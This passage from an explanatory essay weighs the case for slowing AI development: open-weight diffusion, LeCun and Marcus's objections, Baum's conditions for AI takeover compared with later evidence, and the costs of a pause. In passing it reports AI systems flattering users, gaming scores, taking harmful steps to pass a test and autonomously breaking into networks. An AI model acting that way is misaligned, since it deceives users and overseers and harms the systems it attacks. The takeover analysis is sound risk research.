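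New abilities also reach people faster than they used to. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s the price of a computer and a slow telephone connection gave families years to get used to the internet. An AI company can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. They think people still learn to use it slowly. But they once attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, and now consider it partly justified, because people no longer have time to adjust before they can get the technology.

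A developer can withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The same is true of any published program, including a drug-design model, but few can do as many things. In AISI's measurements, a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models at hacking. If this ability doubles every 4 months, a model that far behind can handle tasks about 30% to 50% as long as those the strongest models can handle. Kapoor and Narayanan put the general gap at "at most a few months".

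A restriction on closed models therefore delays access to an ability by only months, until an open-weight model offers much the same. An 18-month rule-making process would take two and a half to four and a half times as long as AISI's gap. A few months could still be very useful to a company that has to fix a known weakness, but they are of little use to a town hospital that must first find the money to hire any security staff.

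### If language models are a dead end

In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, described language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". He wants systems with a "world model", which predicts what the world will be like after an action and can therefore be used for planning. They would learn from images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text. His company, AMI Labs, is building this alternative and had just raised over $1 billion, so he has a financial interest in the answer, as do the companies he criticises.

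At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). His company sells language models, which makes his caution about them more notable. He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. A person can evidently believe current models are far from human-level intelligence and still want developers to be careful.

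The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models recognise statistical patterns in text without forming a general understanding of the world. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also argue that deep learning, the method behind all these networks, has basic limits that only new methods can overcome. The Othello experiment suggests that a network can form some understanding of a board game, though a board game is far simpler than the world.

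These objections don't defeat the argument, because language models don't need to be as intelligent as people to be used for hacking and phishing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably lacked the kind of understanding Marcus has in mind, but the company still had to replace its stolen credentials. If LeCun and Marcus are right, the case for caution is much weaker for the most extreme risks, such as takeover by language models alone, but most of the case for caution about misuse and accidents remains.

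If LeCun succeeds in building an AI that plans well by predicting the results of its actions, that system might need more caution than a language model, for the same reasons. Carlini writes that most of the harms he discusses would remain if developers switched to another method, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to AI in general. Nobody has shown that predicting text makes a system uniquely dangerous, so the concern is particular to language models mainly because they are the first systems to combine breadth, ease of use and the ability to act.

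### Seven conditions for a takeover

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked what an AI system would need in order to take over the world, and how close language models came. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, writes the risk as a product:

R = P_T × P_K

P_T is the probability that a system is able to take over, and it depends on six abilities, which Baum takes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. P_K is the probability that a system able to take over would do so with catastrophic results, and it depends on the system's goals. Baum gives no numbers, because nobody knows exactly how the abilities combine, and he warns that the list of abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

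He concluded that the models of 2024 fell well short, mostly because they planned badly. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words reversed, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Much has changed since then:

| Condition | Baum's judgement in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Only in narrow areas | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own rating |
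| Strategy | Poor even at simple planning | Agents coordinated a break-in over several days, but showed poor judgement in research |
| Manipulating people | Some ability, mostly in limited settings | AI out-persuaded elite debaters, though most of the effect faded |
| Hacking | A tool for human attackers | Agents attacked real and simulated networks without human direction |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Agents did all the engineering for two papers, which expert graders rejected |
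| Economic productivity | Useful, but held back by errors | Heavy use in programming; no model met Epoch's standard for an employee |
| Dangerous goals | Hard to determine | Agents took harmful steps to do well on a test, with no sign of seeking wider control |

The clearest change is in hacking. Baum saw a large gap between helping a human hacker and carrying out an attack independently, and agents have since done the latter. He also said he would be much more concerned if existing language models did most of the work of developing new ones. They don't yet, by Anthropic's count, but their share has grown quickly. Strategy, which Baum considered perhaps the most important ability, is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed.

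As one possible limit on progress, he cited a projection that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. This limit has held models back less than it might have, and they kept improving that year, largely through the later stages of training.

Baum did not think that models like those of 2024 justified extreme measures. He recommended watching for signs that models were getting closer to meeting the seven conditions, and taking stronger measures, possibly including a halt to further research, if they appeared. By that standard the case for caution is stronger now than when he wrote, though the table doesn't show that any model could take over. Fast progress is a problem for this approach because watching for signs works only if people have enough time to act between a sign and the danger, and nobody knows how much time they would have.

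### The costs of slowing down

Even if fast progress adds to the danger, slowing it might do more harm than good. Kapoor and Narayanan object that governments would need a great deal of power to keep dangerous abilities away from the public. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can control, but the basic methods of AI are widely known. To prevent misuse, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps decide which research people may publish. The advanced chips used for training are easier to control, but controlling them would not affect models already in circulation.

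They compare this with encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison shows that a government can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that every restriction is a mistake, since encryption mainly protects people, while a model that can hack may help either attackers or defenders.

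A slowdown can also help rivals. A leading company that stops for six months may lose its whole lead if others are only a few months behind. That makes the world less safe if the new leader is less careful, and Gray Swan's comparison of how often models game their scores suggests that developers differ a lot. Enforcing a pause on everyone has its own dangers. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide halt that states would enforce with military action, including airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Baum points out that this could raise the risk of war between nuclear powers.

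Progress might also jump when a pause ends. Bengio and colleagues' 2023 estimates for spending and chips imply that the computing power of the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold (3 × 1.4) a year. If money and chips kept accumulating through a six-month pause, the first training run afterwards could use

4.2^0.5 ≈ 2

times as much computing power as the last one before it. Such a jump would bring models back to the level they would have reached without a pause, and no higher. Meanwhile, people would have had six more months to prepare. But they would have had less time with the models in between, which researchers need if they are to find faults before the stronger ones arrive. How large the jump would be is unknown, because a pause might also discourage investors or leave researchers free to improve their methods.

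The people who stand to benefit from AI would have to wait as well. Amodei has written that it could prevent most cancer and double the human lifespan. As a rough guide, suppose AI's benefits were the same every year, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of them. A six-month delay costs half a year of benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than

0.5 / 50 = 1 percentage point

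That threshold is low for someone who shares Christiano's estimate of the danger, but impossible to meet for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1%. The calculation also counts only the benefits of AI, and including the lives lost in a catastrophe would lower the threshold. It is harder to determine whether a given pause would reduce the risk at all.

Investing less in language models may sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems if the resources go elsewhere. Carlini repeats a report that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, made employees working on AI for drug discovery give up their chips so that it could build a rival to ChatGPT. Less investment might therefore speed up some medical research while slowing other work.

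Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, for example by paying experts to find weaknesses in hospital software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether the threat comes from a language model or from a person without one, and they let society respond faster without delaying research. But they require money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that even proposals both camps support, such as transparency and outside audits, had not yet led to concrete federal action.
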